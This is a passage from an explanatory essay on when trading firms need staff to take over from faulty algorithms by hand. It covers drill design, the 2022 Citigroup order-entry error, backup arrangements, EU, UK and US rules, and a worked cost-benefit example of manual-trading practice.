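Experiments give better evidence about how to practise. In 2013 Casner and two colleagues reported testing 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that regular training covers. The pilots responded well and consistently when an emergency unfolded as it did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly.

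Annemarie Landman and colleagues followed this up in 2018 with 20 pilots. Half practised control problems in a predictable order, and the other half in varied situations without knowing what was coming. In a later surprise test, the second group was better at applying what it had learned. The groups were small, and the experiment doesn't show how long the advantage lasts. Still, it suggests that a trading firm should vary its drills, because traders who only rehearse the crash of May 2010 may not be prepared for a different crisis.

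### When a fallback causes the error

People enter more orders by hand both in practice and in emergencies, and some of those orders will be wrong. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, a client asked Citigroup's London firm to sell 24,800 futures on a world share index. A trader planned to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. One of the desk's two tools for building such a basket was unavailable, so the trader "manually entered" the basket in the order system, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

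The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of the index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the order got through the checks because the trader looked at a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

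A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that a trader could override. Limits that nobody could override stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the remaining $196 billion.

An execution algorithm began selling. Further controls blocked or suspended most of the orders, but the algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, and an index of European shares fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close. The desk responsible for monitoring that morning was covering for absent colleagues. Its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling.

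The trader found the mistake at 9:07 by looking at the firm's exposure. The firm should have been about $1.1 billion long, meaning that it would gain if prices rose, but the screen showed that it was $800 million short, and the figure was growing. Knowing what the position should be helped the trader find the mistake more than hundreds of alerts did. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10, after several attempts.

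Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, called the case the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

The case doesn't show skill decay. The regulators' notices don't include how often the trader entered baskets this way, and an algorithm chose the timing of the sales. The regulators mainly blamed the firm's controls. Its New York desk had used a fixed limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, and London added one of $4 billion eleven days after the error. That limit would have blocked the whole order. But it is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order with one extra zero, for $580 million, would still get through.

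An earlier error at the same firm was closer to a manual takeover. In May 2018 a client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two by hand and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, just before the closing auction ended. They knew how to split an order, but nobody had told them that this one was paired with a sale, and they didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

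Firms should apply strict limits to emergency screens and practice accounts, and rehearse with some of the usual data missing. More typing practice would probably not have prevented Citigroup's error, but a drill in which the price feed failed might have revealed the misleading price of −1.

### Arrangements that reduce the need for a takeover

Several arrangements can do part of the work instead of a trader:

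| Arrangement | What it covers | What it leaves to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Kill switch | Stopping the algorithm and cancelling orders | Finding and reducing the position; deciding when to resume |
| Automatic hedging | Part of reducing the risk | Checking the position; losses that the hedge doesn't match |
| Reserve algorithm | Reducing the position; resuming with wide spreads | Setting its limits; anything without a reliable price |
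| Second broker | Reducing the position; finishing client orders | Giving the broker correct instructions; judging the price |
| Market-wide halt | None of the four tasks, but it gives people time | Finding and reducing the position; resuming after the halt |

None of these shows what the firm holds. To find out, the firm needs records from outside the faulty system, which a program can compare with the firm's own.

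A firm can automate even the decision to stop. Under the European Commission's regulation, a trading system must switch itself off after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, and stay off until a designated person restarts it. Such a control could have stopped ATD's doubling program before anyone reached for the red button. But a limit that is too low will interrupt sound programs on busy days, when the market most needs them.

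Automatic hedging works only if the position is recorded correctly. If a faulty program has bought $3 million of shares but recorded only $1 million, an automatic sale of $1 million in index futures leaves $2 million unhedged. Hedging also requires an open market, which ruled out CME futures during the November 2025 outage.

A reserve algorithm should be simple. It might sell no more than 5 per cent of each minute's volume and stop selling if the price falls below a set level, a safeguard that the mutual fund company's program lacked in 2010. The reserve also needs its own data feed and servers. If the main program fails on one day in 100 and an entirely separate reserve fails on one day in 50, both should fail on about one day in 5,000. But if half of the main program's failures come from a price feed that both programs use, both will fail on about one day in 200.

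A second broker can take over client orders or sell a position when the firm's own systems are down, but the firm has to open the accounts, agree credit limits and test the connection in advance. This works best when the fault is limited to the firm, because the second broker may not find buyers either when traders are withdrawing from the whole market. If the firm asks the broker to buy the whole position at a fixed price, as Knight did with Goldman Sachs, somebody still has to judge whether the price is acceptable.

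Market-wide halts give supervisors who haven't been following the market closely time to catch up. US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, unless the fall comes late in the afternoon. At 20 per cent it stops for the rest of the day. Trading was halted four times in March 2020, each time at the 7 per cent threshold. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least 15 minutes before taking over. But the firm can't sell its shares during a halt, and the price may be much lower afterwards.

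### A position that nobody can price

The hardest case for all these arrangements is an open position with no reliable price. Suppose a pricing program fails while a bank holds bonds with a face value of €20 million. They last traded three days ago at 97 per cent of face value, and similar bonds have since fallen about three points, which suggests a price of about 94. But only one dealer bids, at 88, and two others don't answer the phone.

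The reserve algorithm has no current price to work from. Futures on government bonds can protect the bank against a rise in interest rates but not against doubts about the company whose bonds it holds. A second broker may agree to look for buyers but won't promise a price.

Selling everything to the one bidder raises €17.6 million. A trader who knows the likely buyers might instead sell €2 million at 91 to test the market and then find buyers for the rest at 90, which brings in €18.02 million, or €420,000 more. But if the small sale alerts other dealers and the best bid for the remainder drops to 85, the total is €17.12 million, or €480,000 less than the first offer. The decision depends on who might want the bonds, whether they will talk, and how long the bank can wait. No arrangement in the table can settle those questions, and practice at entering orders doesn't help much. Traders learn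 to judge them by dealing with those buyers regularly.

The firm can still limit the losses from such decisions. If the program may hold only €2 million of any bond that trades this rarely, selling at 88 instead of 94 costs €120,000, compared with €1.2 million on the full position. With that limit, however, the firm has to turn away some clients every day.

### What the rules require

The European Commission's regulation does not require firms to prove that their staff can trade by hand. Firms must decide which skills their algorithm staff need, keep those skills up to date through continuous training and evaluate them regularly. Staff who submit orders must have training in the order systems and in market abuse. Firms must also have a kill switch and be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

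The rules on business continuity come closest to requiring proof that traders can trade by hand, because a firm must run a yearly test of its plan for managing orders and positions. If the plan says that traders will sell positions by hand, the test should cover that. But the regulation doesn't say how realistic the test must be, and a firm can write a plan that relies on a broker instead. The annual stress test covers systems and controls. A firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and trades of the past six months, but it doesn't have to check whether its traders could cope.

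In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give clients access to one, to have controls that block orders above set credit limits and orders that look like mistakes. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's failure led to the first enforcement case under the rule and a $12 million penalty. Separate rules require traders and people who design trading algorithms to pass a multiple-choice exam, and others require exchanges to test their backup systems with selected members each year. None of these rules requires anyone to show that they can make a sale by hand.

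In a 2025 review, the FCA checked ten firms that trade with their own money against the UK version of the European regulation. It found that some firms' records didn't specify who was allowed to operate each algorithm, and that some simulation tests were too simple. The review didn't discuss manual trading or create new requirements. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal confirmations) that they were making progress.

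European guidance in 2026 put more weight on controls over manual orders. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. According to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, and firms that do it should consider applying the same checks before each order as they would for algorithmic trading. That advice fits the Citigroup case well, but it concerns the system that receives the order, not the skill of the person who enters it.

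The UK has also proposed issuing guidance on exchange outages and removing RTS 8, the technical standard on market-making agreements, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. Removing the standard may weaken some firms' duty to resume quoting, although exchanges could still impose one by contract. The National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes another consultation, which would change the UK version of the 2017 regulation only by removing short-sale markers from firms' records.

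### A year's practice against the loss it avoids

Firms rarely have the figures needed to tell whether practice is worth its cost, but an invented example shows which ones matter. In it, four traders each practise for half a day a month, which adds up to 24 days a year. At $2,000 a day, their time costs $48,000. The simulator costs $60,000, and slightly worse prices on the orders they handle by hand cost $12,000, bringing the year's total to $120,000.

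In a takeover, one of them has to sell $50 million of shares by hand. A rusty trader gets 2 per cent less than the starting price, and a practised one gets 1.2 per cent less. The difference of 0.8 percentage points is worth $400,000. If this happens once every five years, practice saves an average of $80,000 a year and isn't worth the cost. If it happens every two years, practice saves $200,000 a year and is. The table gives the average yearly saving for other assumptions:

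| A takeover by hand happens | Practice improves the price by 0.2 points | By 0.8 points | By 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | $10,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Every five years | $20,000 | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| Every two years | $50,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 |

Only three of the nine results exceed $120,000. A firm can estimate how often takeovers happen from its own incident records, counting only those in which somebody had to trade. Nobody has measured how much practice improves the prices traders get, but a few simulator sessions comparing practised and rusty traders would give the firm a first estimate at much less than the cost of a full year's programme.

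Errors during practice could change the answer. If practising with real orders carries a one-in-500 chance each year of a $48 million loss like Citigroup's, the expected yearly cost rises by $96,000 to $216,000, and practice pays for itself in only one of the nine cases. If each practice order is capped at $1 million, even a 10 per cent loss on a mistaken order would be $100,000, and the same one-in-500 chance would add only $200 a year.

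Backup arrangements also reduce the value of practice. Suppose a reserve algorithm and a second broker together cost $150,000 a year and handle four out of five takeovers as well as a practised trader would. For the firm that has a takeover every two years, where practice is worth 0.8 points, the backups save $160,000 a year. That barely covers their cost, and practice alone would be the better buy. But once the firm has the backups, people have to trade by hand only once every ten years, and the full practice programme saves just $40,000 a year, or $100,000 if the remaining takeovers are the hardest ones, where practice is worth 2 points. Such a firm would do better with a cheaper programme of daily price predictions and a few varied drills.

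A high-frequency firm that quotes 500 stocks and has no duty to trade has good reason to spend money on backups before manual practice, because backups can handle far more stocks than a person could. A bank that deals in rarely traded bonds has more reason to practise, because the cases still left to its traders are mostly those in which an algorithm has no price. The best way to keep those traders in practice may be to have them handle some ordinary client trades all year round.

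An average yearly cost understates the danger of a loss that could ruin the firm. A one-in-100 chance each year of losing $10 million costs $100,000 a year on average, but a firm with $8 million of capital would not survive the loss, so it should be willing to pay more than $100,000 a year to remove the risk.

The calculation also includes only the firm's own money. When a dealer withdraws, its clients and other investors may get much worse prices, but the dealer has no financial reason to practise for their benefit. Regulators could require firms to prove that their staff can trade by hand. But a dealer whose staff passed the test could still choose to withdraw in a crisis, as many dealers did from sterling in 2016.
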